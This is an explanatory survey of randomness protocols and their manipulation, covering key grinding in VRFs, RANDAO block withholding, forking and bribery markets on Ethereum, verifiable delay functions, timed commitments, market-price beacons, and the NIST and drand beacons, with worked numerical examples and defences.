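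### Choosing a key after seeing the input

Agents must register their keys before the input is known, because an agent that already knows the input can generate $m$ keys, compute the output of each, and register the key with the lowest output. The three honest agents have one key each, and all $m+3$ outputs are equally likely to be the lowest, so the cheating agent wins with probability $m/(m+3)$.

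| Keys tried | Chance of winning against three honest agents |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 10 | 77% |
| 100 | 97% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% |

Uniqueness doesn't prevent this kind of grinding, because each key the agent tries has only one output for a given input. The registered key is ordinary, so nobody can detect the cheating by examining it. The agents can prevent it by closing registration before anyone can predict the input. A date or a counter is a bad input because an operator could compute each key's outputs for years ahead and choose a key that wins on the nights it cares about.

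Closing registration in time may not be enough if an agent can register a malformed key. In *On the (Un)biasability of Existing Verifiable Random Functions*, Carnemolla, Catalano and colleagues point out that the original definition promises random-looking outputs only for honestly generated keys. In one family of VRFs, the secret key contains a number for each bit of the input, and the output depends on the product of the numbers whose bits are 1. A cheater can set these numbers to $\alpha, \alpha^2, \alpha^3, \ldots$, so that the output depends only on the sum of the positions of the 1s. For a 256-bit input, this sum is at most 32,896, so the function has at most 32,897 different outputs. The cheater can correctly guess the output for a random input about once in 3,000 attempts, when a correct guess should be practically impossible.

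Carnemolla and colleagues examine 20 constructions whose security proofs don't treat a hash function as ideal. None meets the strictest of three standards for resisting malicious keys, and 13 fail even the weakest. A simple remedy is to hash the result before using it, which works if the hash function behaves like a truly random one. The elliptic-curve version in *RFC 9381* does this, and it protects against malicious keys as long as the verifiers also check that each public key is valid.

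### Ethereum's running random value

Withholding becomes more useful when agents combine their outputs into one shared value. Uniqueness limits each agent to one value, but the last agent to publish can compute the result with and without its contribution before deciding whether to publish. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in RANDAO, the randomness beacon that Ethereum uses to choose who adds blocks to its blockchain.

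Ethereum divides time into 12-second slots and groups 32 slots into an epoch. Each slot has one proposer, who may add a block. Proposers come from the validators, who each deposit, or "stake", at least 32 ether. An operator whose validators hold 20% of the total stake gets a fifth of the slots on average.

In Ethereum, each proposer signs the number of the current epoch and includes the signature in its block. Ethereum then hashes the signature and XORs the hash into a running value. The signature scheme allows only one valid signature for each key and message, so the proposer can't try different ones. If the proposer doesn't publish its block, the slot stays empty and the running value doesn't change. The value at the end of the epoch seeds the selection of proposers for the epoch after next.

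Suppose an operator holds the last two slots of an epoch. The running value before them is 0110 (the real one has 256 bits), and the operator's two contributions are 1010 and 0011.

| Blocks the operator publishes | Final value | Blocks it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1111 | 0 |
| Only the first | 1100 | 1 |
| Only the second | 0101 | 1 |
| Neither | 0110 | 2 |

Before it chooses, the operator can work out which slots each seed would give it. If it holds the last $k$ slots of an epoch, called its tail, it can choose among $2^k$ seeds, as with the last reveals in other draws. Withholding a block earlier in the epoch doesn't help it, because an honest proposer's later contribution makes the final seed unpredictable again.

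### How many extra slots withholding earns

Suppose an operator with 20% of the stake holds only the last slot. It can publish or withhold its block, and each choice produces a seed that gives it 6.4 of the 32 slots on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.3. The better of the two seeds gives it about 7.7. To get that seed, it must withhold its block in a little less than half of cases, since it can publish when the two are equally good. After subtracting the missed blocks, it gains about 0.84 slots on average. It holds the last slot in only one epoch out of five, so it averages about 0.17 extra slots per epoch.

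The operator can do better by planning ahead, because a seed that gives it a long tail also gives it more choices later. *Taming Iterative Grinding Attacks on Blockchain Beacons* (2025) identifies this as a common weakness of blockchain beacons, whose output in one epoch often serves as the seed for the next. *Optimal RANDAO Manipulation in Ethereum* (Alpturer and Weinberg, 2024) calculates that, for an operator with 20% of the stake, a tail of one slot is worth 0.90 slots in future gains and a tail of two is worth 1.66.

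Reynouard describes a decision where these values matter. Suppose that publishing gives the operator two slots, both at the end of an epoch, while withholding gives it four slots, none of them at the end. The operator should publish, because including the tail makes publishing worth 2 + 1.66 = 3.66, while withholding is worth 4 − 1 = 3. Without the tail value, publishing would be worth only 2, and withholding would be better.

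Alpturer and Weinberg use these values to find the best possible strategy for an operator whose rivals are all honest and for whom every block is worth the same:

| Share of stake | Share of slots under the best strategy | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.001% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 5.048% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 10.188% | 1.9% |
| 20% | 20.678% | 3.4% |
| 30% | 31.452% | 4.8% |
| 40% | 42.624% | 6.6% |

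With 20% of the stake, the gain is about 0.22 slots per epoch.

Real blocks differ in value. A proposer may profit from how it orders transactions, and some of this profit passes to the next proposer if a slot stays empty. Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg (2026), in *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV*, extend the calculation to such rewards. For an operator with 30% of the stake, the gain rises from 4.8% to about 5.1% if 40% of a missed block's reward passes to the next block. If five or more consecutive blocks earn a bonus worth ten ordinary blocks, the gain is about 10%. An operator might earn such a bonus by holding a false price long enough to trigger other people's trades.

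These rewards are illustrative. Alpturer and colleagues note that there is little sign of operators systematically profiting from consecutive blocks on Ethereum today. But in their model, the operator can't change its plan when it sees an unusually valuable block during the epoch, so a more flexible operator might gain more.

### A small average gain and a single large prize

An operator's average share of slots understates how much it can bias a dispute that agents settle with one bit of RANDAO. An operator with 20% of the stake doesn't control the last slot in 80% of epochs, so in those it gets the bit it wants half the time. In 16% of epochs it controls only the last slot and can choose between two seeds, which raises its chance to 75%. In another 3.2% it controls just the last two and can choose among four seeds, which raises its chance to about 94%. Including longer runs of final slots,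 it gets its preferred bit about 56% of the time. That is a bias of about 0.06, even though its share of slots rises by less than 0.01. The operator loses only a block or so by withholding, which may be worth less to it than winning the dispute.

An operator that knows about a valuable draw in advance can do much better by steering earlier epochs to get a useful tail at the right time. In the model in *RANDAO target slot attack analysis*, staking firms that temporarily control 33% of the validators get the particular slot they want 99.5% of the time. They wait for a favourable position several epochs earlier, then use each manipulation to prepare for the next.

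### Removing a rival's block

An operator can also change the seed by removing somebody else's contribution. Nagy, Tapolcai and colleagues, in *Forking the RANDAO*, explain how to do this when the operator holds the second-to-last slot of one epoch and the first slot of the next, with an honest proposer in between:

1. The operator builds a block in its first slot but keeps it hidden.
2. The honest proposer doesn't see that block, so it builds on an earlier one.
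3. In the next slot, the operator publishes its hidden block with a new one on top. There are now two competing branches, and validators follow the one with more votes.

If the operator has a share $\alpha$ of the stake, its validators have by then voted for its branch in two slots, which gives the branch a weight of $2\alpha$. Ethereum adds a bonus of 0.4 for a new block that arrives on time. The honest branch has a weight of $1-\alpha$. The operator's branch therefore wins if

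$$2\alpha + 0.4 \ge 1 - \alpha,$$

or if $\alpha$ is at least 0.2. The honest block then drops out of the chain along with its contribution to the seed, and the operator keeps both its own blocks. The operator also sees the honest contribution before it has to decide. If it prefers the seed with that contribution, it can give up its hidden block instead.

Nagy and colleagues estimate that combining this method with withholding could double the number of extra slots. It also does more harm to others, because the honest proposer loses its reward and users see transactions that looked confirmed disappear.

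### Selling the choice of seed

A proposer that doesn't care about the seed can sell its choice to someone who does. Soóki-Tóth, Seres and colleagues wrote a smart contract for such sales (*Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?*, 2025). The seller reveals its contributions for the tail slots, so everyone can work out the possible seeds once the epoch's other contributions are public. Buyers then bid on which blocks the seller should publish. Afterwards, the seller submits block records that prove which slots stayed empty, and the contract pays the seller the matching bids.

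Suppose the bids for publishing the last block total 5, the bids for withholding it total 8, and the block itself is worth 1. The seller gets 6 by publishing and 8 by withholding, so it withholds. Ethereum doesn't confiscate a validator's stake for missing a block. At July 2025 prices, the contract's fees were only $7.84 to set it up, $0.57 to make an offer and $0.83 to collect payment.

The market would let agents with no stake bias the seed. Every epoch has a last proposer, so if all last proposers were willing to sell, a buyer with no competitors could get the bit it wanted 75% of the time. A buyer might also pay for a favourable result in a lottery that uses RANDAO, rather than for extra slots. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues show that the market would be cheap to run, but they don't estimate how many validators would use it.

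### Has anyone done it?

Researchers have so far found no evidence of systematic manipulation on Ethereum. Alpturer and Weinberg examined more than 125,000 epochs, about a year and a half of blocks, and found that proposers missed 0.95% of slots on average. Proposers missed more at the start of an epoch, when they had less time to react to their assignments, but not noticeably more at the end. Nagy and colleagues found no statistically significant traces of withholding or forking.

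This is good evidence that no large operator manipulates RANDAO at every opportunity. According to Nagy and colleagues, an operator with 20% of the stake would leave about one slot in 340 empty by withholding blocks, or about 0.09 slots per epoch. Nearly all of these would be in the last few positions of the epoch, where about 1% of slots are normally empty. This pattern would be easy to see in 125,000 epochs.

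The same data can't rule out occasional manipulation for a large prize. At the normal rate, proposers would miss the last slot about 1,200 times in that many epochs, so a few dozen deliberate misses would not be noticeable. Agents who plan to settle something valuable with RANDAO should give more weight to the modelled attacks than to the clean record, especially since most past seeds may not have been worth manipulating.

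### Longer epochs and penalties for missed blocks

Longer epochs reduce the percentage gain in slots. An operator with 20% of the stake who can choose the better of two seeds gets about 20% more slots than average in an epoch of 32 slots, but only about 10% more in one of 128, because luck evens out over more slots. Splitting a machine's week into many slots helps for the same reason. Alpturer and colleagues find that the gain falls with epoch length for all four kinds of reward they consider.

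However, longer epochs don't make a single bit any harder to bias. They would also make proposers' slots public earlier. Proposers currently know their slots at least 6.4 minutes ahead, and potential bribers can see them at the same time.

A penalty for missed blocks at the end of an epoch makes withholding more expensive. Alpturer and colleagues test one that covers the last eight slots. A missed block in the last slot has weight 1, one in the slot before has weight 7/8, and so on down to 1/8. If $C$ of the eight blocks are missing and their weights add up to $S$, the penalty is

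$$\kappa\left(1+\frac{C}{8}\right)S,$$

where $\kappa$ sets the overall level. Missing only the last block costs $1.125\kappa$, and missing the last two costs about $2.34\kappa$. For operators with 5% to 10% of the stake, they find levels of $\kappa$ at which no strategy does noticeably better than honesty. Larger operators and more uneven rewards call for larger penalties.

Small validators miss about 1–2% of their slots by accident, and the rule penalizes them fairly lightly for this. If an accidental miss is equally likely anywhere in the epoch and no other blocks are missing, the average penalty is about $0.16\kappa$. A flat penalty of $\kappa$ for every missed block would be about six times as large.

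Like deposits, penalties that cancel the ordinary gain from manipulation can still fail to deter a validator who has a large side bet or bribe. They could also punish the wrong validator after a forking attack, because the attack leaves the honest proposer's slot empty. To avoid this, Ethereum would have to distinguish blocks that others removed from blocks that their proposers withheld.

Other designs change how proposers contribute. In *EIP-7998*, aryaethn suggests making each signature depend on the previous random value, so that proposers can't work out their contributions far in advance. The last proposer would still know that value when its turn came and could decide whether to publish its contribution. *Unpredictable RANDAO* would replace the single proposer with a committee that signs jointly, which would reduce the choice from $2^k$ seeds to $k+1$.

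### Choosing a leader by lowest output

The blockchain Algorand uses VRFs to choose participants in proportion to their stake. Each account evaluates its own VRF, so nobody else knows it has been chosen until it publishes the proof. This makes it harder to work out in advance whom to bribe or attack than in Ethereum, where the list of proposers is public.

Ferreira and colleagues write that Algorand's method eliminates the last-revealer attack, but participants can still gain by withholding. In the usual model of such protocols, the account with the lowest output leads the round, and its output becomes the input for the next one. Suppose an operator's accounts have the two lowest outputs, 0.02 and 0.05, and the lowest honest output is 0.09. The operator leads the round whether it publishes 0.02 or withholds it and publishes 0.05, so it can choose between two inputs for the next round. It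 can also withhold both, which gives it a third choice of input, but then the honest account leads the current round.

An operator with the $j$ lowest outputs has $j+1$ choices, compared with $2^j$ for a tail of $j$ slots in Ethereum. It also knows less about each choice, because it can compute its own accounts' next outputs but not its rivals'. To exploit all its choices, it must see the honest outputs before it has to publish its own.

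Alpturer and Weinberg compare protocols like Algorand's with Ethereum for a well-connected operator with 10% of the stake. Earlier research found that the operator's best strategy in protocols like Algorand's lets it lead between 10.08% and 10.15% of rounds, compared with 10.19% of slots in Ethereum. The operator gains less in Algorand's case, but in both systems it can benefit from sometimes withholding a valid output.

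## Can a forced delay stop the last mover from choosing?

An Ethereum proposer with the last slot of an epoch gains by withholding its contribution because it can work out both possible seeds before it has to act. Designers can remove this advantage by making the result slow to compute. Suppose all participants must contribute by noon, and turning their contributions into the result takes an hour even on the fastest machine. The last participant can still choose whether to contribute, but it must decide before it can compute either possible result.

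### A long chain of squarings

A verifiable delay function (VDF) takes a set amount of sequential computation to evaluate but is quick to check. Boneh, Bonneau and colleagues (2018), in *Verifiable Delay Functions*, formalized the idea with three algorithms:

- **Setup** produces public parameters for a chosen number of steps $T$.
- **Eval** turns an input into an output and a proof. It takes about $T$ steps, even on many processors.
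- **Verify** checks the output and proof quickly.

Each input to a verifiable delay function (VDF) has only one output that passes the check, so whoever does the computation can't substitute another. A VDF adds no randomness of its own, so anyone who can predict the input far enough ahead can also compute the output early.

The usual construction squares a number over and over, keeping only the remainder after division by $N$, the product of two secret primes:

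$$y = x^{2^T} \bmod N.$$

As a toy example, let $N = 11 \times 23 = 253$, $x = 3$ and $T = 8$.

| Squarings done | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder | 3 | 9 | 81 | 236 | 36 | 31 | 202 | 71 | 234 |

Each squaring needs the remainder from the one before, so a thousand machines can't divide the chain. Boneh and Naor note in *Timed Commitments* that the known parallel methods either save little time or need an impractical number of processors.

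Anyone who knows the primes can take a shortcut. Exponents that differ by a multiple of $(11-1)(23-1) = 220$ give the same remainder here, so $3^{256}$ gives the same remainder as $3^{36}$. This saves only a few steps when $T$ is 8, but even if $T$ were a billion, the reduced exponent would stay below 220, and someone who knew the primes would finish almost at once.

The checker needs a quick test that doesn't rely on the primes. Boneh, Bünz and Fisch (2018), in *A Survey of Two Verifiable Delay Functions*, compare the proofs devised by Pietrzak and Wesolowski. Wesolowski's uses a random prime $B$, picked after the evaluator has settled on $y$. The evaluator divides $2^T$ by $B$ to get a quotient $q$ and a remainder $r$, and publishes $\pi = x^q \bmod N$. The checker tests whether

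$$\pi^B x^r \equiv y \pmod N,$$

which holds for the correct $y$ because $qB + r = 2^T$. If $B = 5$, then $256 = 51 \times 5 + 1$ and the proof is $3^{51} \bmod 253 = 25$. The checker computes $25^5 \times 3$ and gets the remainder 234, as it should. In practice, the evaluator derives $B$ by hashing $x$ and $y$. If it knew $B$ before committing to $y$, it could pick any $\pi$ and calculate a false $y$ to match.

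### How long the delay has to be

Suppose participants can contribute for $\tau$ seconds, the VDF takes $\Delta$ seconds on honest hardware, and an attacker's hardware is $A$ times as fast. In the worst case, all the other contributions arrive at the start, which gives the attacker nearly the whole window to test its options. Each test takes it $\Delta/A$ seconds. To make sure that the window closes first, Onofri and colleagues require

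$$\Delta > A\tau.$$

With a 60-second window and a tenfold speed advantage, the delay must be more than 600 seconds. If it were only 300, the attacker could test a possible contribution in 30 seconds and still have time to contribute. Extra machines wouldn't shorten a test, but they would let the attacker run several at once. With eight machines each testing a different contribution, the attacker would get the bit it wanted 99.6% of the time.

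| Contribution window | Delay needed against a 3× advantage | Against a 10× advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | over 3 seconds | over 10 seconds |
| 60 seconds | over 3 minutes | over 10 minutes |
| 6.4 minutes (one Ethereum epoch) | over 19 minutes | over 64 minutes |

This makes VDFs awkward for agents that must act quickly. Agents can run draws in parallel and get a new value every minute, but each value still arrives more than ten minutes after its window closes. They also cannot safely settle a new dispute with the latest finished value, because a party with fast hardware may have known that value for several minutes and started the dispute knowing it would win. The agents have to record the dispute before opening the draw that settles it.

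A shorter window reduces the wait, but honest agents with slow connections may then miss it. An agent that needs an answer within a second or two will usually have to use something other than a VDF.

### Commitments that others can force open

Unicorn, an early beacon design, applies a delay to the participants' combined contributions. *RANDGENER* (2023) points out that this requires a slow computation in every run, even when everybody is honest. With timed commitments, participants wait only when somebody quits.

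A timed commitment is one that the recipient can force open with a long computation. In Boneh and Naor's version, Alice chooses the primes herself, so she can jump to any point in the chain of squarings. Suppose she uses the chain from 3 to 234 above. She publishes both ends and hides her bit by XORing it with the last binary digit of 71, the number just before 234. That digit is 1, so if her bit is 0, she publishes a 1.

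Bob can't easily work backwards from 234 to 71, because finding the right square root is as hard as factoring 253. He can work forwards from 3, but first he needs to know that the chain ends at 234. So Alice also publishes $3^2$, $3^4$ and $3^{16}$, which are 9, 81 and 36, and proves in zero knowledge that each exponent is the square of the one before, up to $3^{256} = 234$. A chain of a trillion squarings needs only about 40 such proofs. The published values do shorten Bob's work, since he can start at 36 and reach 71 in three squarings instead of seven.

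Boneh and Naor use this to repair the telephone coin toss:

1. Alice makes a timed commitment to a random bit $a$.
2. Bob sends a random bit $b$. Alice accepts it only if it arrives before a short deadline.
3. Alice opens her commitment, and the result is $a$ XOR $b$. If she refuses, Bob forces the commitment open and computes the same result.

Suppose forced opening takes an hour on ordinary hardware and Bob has one minute to reply. Alice gains no influence by quitting, because Bob will still get the result. Bob can choose his bit to get the outcome he wants only if his hardware is about sixty times as fast as ordinary hardware.

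This gives a negligible bias in three messages, which Cleve's theorem would normally rule out. The theorem assumes that a party can compute its backup bit before its next message is due. Bob can't, because his takes an hour to compute. Alice can compute hers in time, but her last message doesn't affect Bob's output because his earlier message already settled the result.

*Non-Malleable Time-Lock Puzzles and Applications* (Freitag, Komargodski and colleagues) extends the method to groups of any size. Each participant publishes a puzzle that contains a random bit, then reveals the solution. If some participants don't reveal theirs, the others solve those puzzles. The result is the XOR of all the bits, and it is fair as long as one participant is honest. If everybody reveals, nobody has to do a long computation.

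Copying is a problem here too. In the original time-lock puzzle, the creator XORs the message with the end of the chain. Carol can copy Alice's puzzle and flip one bit without solving it, so her hidden bit is always the opposite of Alice's and cancels it, as a copied commitment would. To prevent this, Freitag and colleagues put both the message and a random string inside the puzzle, and use a hash of the two to generate it. Anyone who solves the puzzle can then rebuild it and check whether somebody altered it.

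*RANDGENER* describes a weakness in Bicorn, a family of beacons that use forced opening. If one participant withholds its value after everyone else has published theirs, it can compute the result immediately, while the others have to work through the delay.

### What early knowledge is worth

Fast hardware also lets an attacker learn the result of an ordinary VDF beacon early. With a 60-second window, a 660-second delay and a tenfold speed advantage, honest participants learn the result 720 seconds after the window opens, but the attacker might know it after 66 seconds. The window has closed by then, so the attacker can't change the draw but has almost eleven minutes to bet on it. *Minimal VDF randomness beacon*, a proposal for Ethereum, accepts a similar gap. Users of ordinary hardware would know each value one epoch before its use, and an attacker with hardware $A$ times as fast would know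 it $A$ epochs before.

Shang and Chen calculate when such a head start pays. In their simplest model, an attacker rents hardware that is $\delta$ times as fast as honest hardware, at a cost of $c$ dollars per second. Evaluating a VDF with a delay of $T$ seconds costs it $cT/\delta$. If it finishes first, it gets a reward $V$. The attack therefore doesn't pay on average if

$$T \ge \frac{\delta}{c}\,\mathbb{E}[V].$$

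With a threefold advantage and hardware at 5 cents per second, each dollar of expected reward adds a minute to the required delay.

| Example | Expected reward | Required delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3× advantage, 5 cents per second | $10 | 10 minutes |
| 3× advantage, 5 cents per second | $100 | 100 minutes |
| Ethereum, 2.5× advantage, 0.046 cents per second | $50 | about 3 days |
| Ethereum, same hardware | $10,000 | 629 days |

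The Ethereum rewards are Shang and Chen's figures for what a proposer could earn by ordering transactions in a typical block in 2023 and in an exceptional one. They conclude that delays of a few seconds are unsafe when rewards reach tens of dollars, and that no practical delay would be enough on its own to protect Ethereum.

The model behind these thresholds counts an attack as successful if the attacker finishes before the honest evaluators, even if contributions closed long before. If $\Delta > A\tau$, the last mover still can't choose the result, whether the prize is $10 or $10,000. A large prize matters for bias mainly because it might pay for faster hardware and so increase $A$. The 629 days are what it would take for computing costs alone to make early knowledge unprofitable. Agents can often solve that problem more cheaply by closing bets and other decisions that depend on the draw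 before anyone could know the result, though they can't close bets in outside markets.

Two of the paper's extensions also look wrong. Shang and Chen write that delays must be longer if an attacker can test many inputs, but in their own example the required delay falls from 600 seconds for one input to about 141 seconds for 1,024. They also say that stopping a coalition of ten takes a delay ten times as long, but they calculate this by comparing the coalition's whole reward with one member's share of the cost. Ten agents who split both the cost and the reward have no more reason to attack than one agent acting alone.

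Shang and Chen's practical advice holds up better. They advise designers to add up the rewards from every application that uses the same random value, to plan for the largest reward if they can't rely on the average, and to cap the amount at stake in each draw where possible. They also suggest publishing the chosen delay together with the assumed rewards, hardware speeds and costs, and revising it as these change.

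### Randomness from market prices

A delay can also make a public source usable when some participants can influence it. Onofri and colleagues propose drawing randomness from cryptocurrency trades, which continue day and night. They used every trade made in 2025 in 11 cryptocurrencies on the exchange Binance. For each currency, they recorded a 1 when the price rose from one trade to the next, a 0 when it fell, and nothing when it stayed the same. They then merged the bits from all 11 currencies in time order.

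If agents simply hashed the bits from each five-minute window, the last trader could control the result. Just before the window closed, it could hash the string with each ending that its own trades might produce, then make the trades that gave the best result. This gives it the same kind of choice as a coalition that holds the last reveals, for only the cost of a few trades. If the trader can push the price up, push it down or do nothing, it has three possible endings and gets the bit it wants 87.5% of the time. With ten endings, it gets that bit 99.9% of the time, or a result that normally has a 1-in-10 chance 65% of the time.

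Onofri and colleagues therefore hash the string together with the previous seed, run a VDF on the result, and hash the VDF's output to get the random value. The last hash is necessary because a VDF's output is hard to predict but not uniformly distributed. If the contribution window is five minutes and an attacker can compute the VDF ten times faster than other participants, the delay has to exceed 50 minutes.

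In a second version, several reporters each publish the string they observed, and the beacon uses the one that most of them reported. A verifier whose own data differ slightly can still check the result, which would have helped the auditor in Takoma Park. The reporters don't need to hide their strings, because the last one to report can't work out in time which string would suit it. The delay must also cover the reporting period. If reporting takes a minute, the delay must exceed an hour.

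By a conservative estimate, the median five-minute window of market data had 4,232 bits of entropy and the worst of the year's 105,120 windows had 701, more than the 512 Onofri and colleagues wanted. A window has $\eta$ bits of entropy for an observer whose chance of guessing its string is at most $2^{-\eta}$. With Bitcoin trades alone, about 20% of windows would have had fewer than 512 bits, mostly at quiet times of day. When a window falls short, the beacon publishes a signed refusal instead of a value.

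However, these figures measure how random the data look to the public. A trader knows its own trades in advance, and no statistical test can show how many of the bits came from those trades. To leave 512 bits outside the attacker's control, other people's trades would have to supply 73% of the estimated entropy in the worst window and 12% in the median window. Onofri and colleagues assume that no attacker controls too large a share of the trading.

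With the delay in place, an attacker can still evaluate some price histories in advance and try to push the market into one of them. Landis and Bonneau (2025), in *Randomness beacons from financial data in the presence of an active attacker*, estimate that doing this with the S&P 100, a basket of large American stocks, would require billions of dollars in capital and lose the attacker millions, because its own trades would move prices against it. These estimates don't apply to five-minute cryptocurrency windows. Onofri and colleagues give no dollar cost for those windows and rely instead on the number of possible strings. If the entropy assumption holds, even an attacker who computes $2^{128}$ hashes and $2^{40}$ VDF outputs would have only about a $2^{-88}$ chance of steering the market to a prepared string.

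### Faster machines and hidden shortcuts

Agents have to guess how fast an attacker's hardware is when they set the delay. Suppose they choose a 660-second delay for a 60-second window because they expect an attacker to have a tenfold speed advantage. An attacker with a twentyfold advantage can test its options in 33 seconds and choose the best. The output and its proof will be valid whichever option it picks, so other agents can't detect the cheating from the record. Shang and Chen cite speedups of two to ten times for specialized hardware over simple implementations. Agents can narrow the gap by making sure at least one honest participant has a fast machine, since the others only need to check its proof.

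A mathematical shortcut would be worse than faster hardware, because it could remove almost the whole delay. Cryptographers have proved, for a restricted class of algorithms, that skipping squarings is as hard as factoring $N$. A shortcut may still exist outside that class, and the proof gives no protection against a quantum computer large enough to factor $N$ or any other method that makes factoring easy.

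Whoever generated $N$ may have kept the primes. In a timed commitment, Alice's knowing them does no harm because she already knows her own bit. But in a shared VDF, a participant who knows the primes can evaluate every option immediately and regain full control as the last mover. Participants can reduce this risk by generating $N$ jointly, so that nobody learns the primes unless all of them collude.

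They can also do the squaring in a class group, a mathematical structure whose size is hard to compute, so they don't need secret primes. *Efficient CCA Timed Commitments in Class Groups* (2022) proposes this for timed commitments, and attributes their slow adoption to trusted setup and the difficulty of handling many participants. Freitag and colleagues avoid trusted setup another way, by having the participants generate the public parameters themselves, and only one participant has to be honest.

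## When can agents rely on a public randomness beacon?

Agents that can't wait for a long computation can take their random value from a randomness beacon, a service that publishes fresh random values at regular times. Several organisations now run one. Neither side in a dispute contributes to the value, so neither can withhold a contribution or quit before the draw is over. But both have to trust whoever runs the beacon, and they can still cheat each other if they wait too long to agree on how the value will be used.

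### Signing before the value exists

Agents A and B again want the same machine and have settled on a lottery that gives A a 60% chance. Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues (2019), in *A Reference for Randomness Beacons*, a draft specification from the US standards agency NIST, advise users to fix everything about a draw in advance. For A and B, this means signing an agreement that contains:

- the list of outcomes: 0 to 5 gives the machine to A, and 6 to 9 gives it to B
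- the rule: hash the agreement together with the beacon's value, divide by 10 and take the remainder
- the exact value: the name of the beacon and a future round number or timestamp
- what happens if that value never appears

Because the agreement goes into the hash, each dispute gets its own result even if thousands of agents use the same value. The number of possible 512-bit hashes isn't divisible by ten, but the resulting bias is less than $2^{-128}$.

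B can exploit any detail that is not settled before the beacon publishes its values. If B may choose the round after seeing ten of them, it has a $1 - 0.6^{10}$, or 99.4%, chance of finding one in which it wins. If B may reorder the list afterward, it always wins. For example, if the remainder is 2, B can claim that its numbers were 0 to 3.

Even a complete agreement is unsafe if B can sign it late. A signs first and sends the agreement to B, who waits for the beacon's value. B signs if it has won, and otherwise claims that the offer arrived too late, so the two fight over the machine as they would have without a lottery. Overall, B expects 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.32 = 0.592, while A expects 0.6 × 0.48 = 0.288, which is less than the 0.48 it would get by fighting from the start. A can prevent this by stating that its offer lapses unless a copy with both signatures is on a public, time-stamped record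 before the round.

Some users can't publish their plans in advance. Kelsey and colleagues advise them to use the beacon's value for noon UTC, if possible on the first of the month, so that nobody can suspect them of trying many timestamps.

### A single operator: NIST's beacon

NIST has run a prototype beacon since 2013. Every minute it publishes a record called a pulse, which yields 512 random bits. In the current version, the beacon makes each pulse like this:

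1. It hashes the output of at least two hardware random number generators to get a local value for the next pulse.
2. It puts the hash of that local value in the current pulse as a commitment, next to the local value it committed to a minute earlier.
3. It adds the time and the outputs of earlier pulses, and signs everything.
4. It hashes the whole pulse, including the signature, to get the output that users rely on.

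The pulses form a hash chain. Each contains the output of the one before, so changing an old pulse would change every later one, and anyone who had saved a later pulse could detect the change. Each pulse also contains the first output of the hour, day, month and year, which lets a checker skip most of the chain and link any two pulses 50 years apart using fewer than 200 pulses.

The chain protects old values, but it doesn't show how the operator produced them. Outsiders can't see the generators' output, so a dishonest operator, or an intruder who controls the software, can pick any local value. They can't pick the final output directly, because it is a hash, but they can try many local values and publish the pulse that suits them best. Kelsey and colleagues calculate that a cheater who can make about a million signatures a minute can fix about 20 bits of the output. Making B win the lottery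 would take 2.5 tries on average.

The operator can also predict the values, for instance by replacing the generators with an encrypted counter, and can share the secret key with an outsider. Even if the beacon's program works as intended, someone else who controls its clock could speed it up to produce a day's pulses in an hour. An accomplice in charge of the database could then read them all and release each one on time. The operator can limit such precomputation by adding an unpredictable outside value to the pulses at scheduled times, but it can still try many versions of a pulse once it knows that value.

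Anyone who can shut down the beacon can stop the draw. If a pulse is more than 15 seconds late, the specification requires the beacon to skip it permanently, so agents need a fallback. Moving to the next pulse is risky because an insider who can block a pulse but not alter it could suppress one in which B loses, which would raise B's chance from 40% to $1 - 0.6^2 = 64\%$. If the agents cancel the lottery and fight instead, B gets 0.592, the same as it gets by signing late.

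The commitment in each pulse lets users combine beacons run by different organisations. Suppose one beacon is honest and another isn't. At 12:00 both publish commitments to their next local values, and at 12:01 they reveal those values. Users then hash together the two local values, both 12:00 outputs and their own agreement. The dishonest beacon had to commit before it saw the honest one's value, so it can't change its own value in response. But at 12:01 it can wait up to 15 seconds, compute the result and skip its pulse if the result is unfavourable. If that happens, Kelsey and colleagues tell users to abandon the attempt. Trying again would give the dishonest beacon another chance at a favourable result, as in any commit-reveal draw.

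In early 2025, NIST still described the service as a beta version and a work in progress.

### A group of operators: drand

The beacon drand divides the operator's power among a group. According to drand's *Join us as a partner!*, 15 independent organisations run it under the name League of Entropy. One of its networks publishes a value every 3 seconds, according to *future drand*, a code library for smart contracts. A fixed formula converts any future time into the number of a round, so agents can name a round in advance. On a network with 3-second rounds, the round that starts an hour after launch is number 1,201.

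Each value is the hash of a threshold signature, which any $t$ of $n$ key holders can make together but fewer than $t$ cannot. As a toy example, let $t = 2$ and $n = 3$, and let the group's secret key be 3. The polynomial $f(x) = 3 + 5x$, with remainders after division by 11, gives nodes 1, 2 and 3 the shares 8, 2 and 7. Suppose the round number hashes to 4. Somebody who knew the whole key would compute $4^3$, divide by 23 and get the remainder 18. Each node instead raises 4 to the power of its own share, which gives the partial signatures 9, 16 and 8. Any two nodes can then combine theirs:

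| Nodes that sign | Combination | Remainder after division by 23 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | $9^2 \times 16^{10}$ | 18 |
| 1 and 3 | $9^7 \times 8^5$ | 18 |
| 2 and 3 | $16^3 \times 8^9$ | 18 |

The exponents are the coefficients in the formula that recovers a secret from its shares. For nodes 1 and 2, the formula is $2f(1) - f(2)$, so the exponents are 2 and −1. The −1 is equivalent to 10 because only remainders after division by 11 matter.

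drand's *Cryptography* describes the real version, which does this on an elliptic curve with a scheme called BLS. Anyone can check the finished signature with the group's public key. No member ever holds the whole secret key, because the members create it by adding up random numbers that they have shared among themselves, much as an honest majority can toss a coin.

BLS allows only one valid signature for each key and message, whichever members sign. A member who withholds its partial signature therefore can't change the value, whereas a missing block in Ethereum's RANDAO produces a different seed. Withholding can only prevent the value from appearing, and only if fewer than $t$ members still sign.

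A coalition of $t$ members can compute the value of every future round, though it can't change any of them. To stop the beacon, $n - t + 1$ members have to stay silent. drand requires $t$ to be more than half of $n$, and a higher threshold makes the beacon harder to predict but easier to stop:

| Threshold with 15 members | Members needed to predict | Members needed to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 8 |
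| 10 | 10 | 6 |
| 12 | 12 | 4 |

A coalition is more dangerous if it already has $t$ members when the group creates its key. According to drand's *Security Model*, such a coalition can see the honest members' shares before it sends its own. It could therefore try many contributions and choose one that produces a key whose random values favor it in the rounds it cares about.

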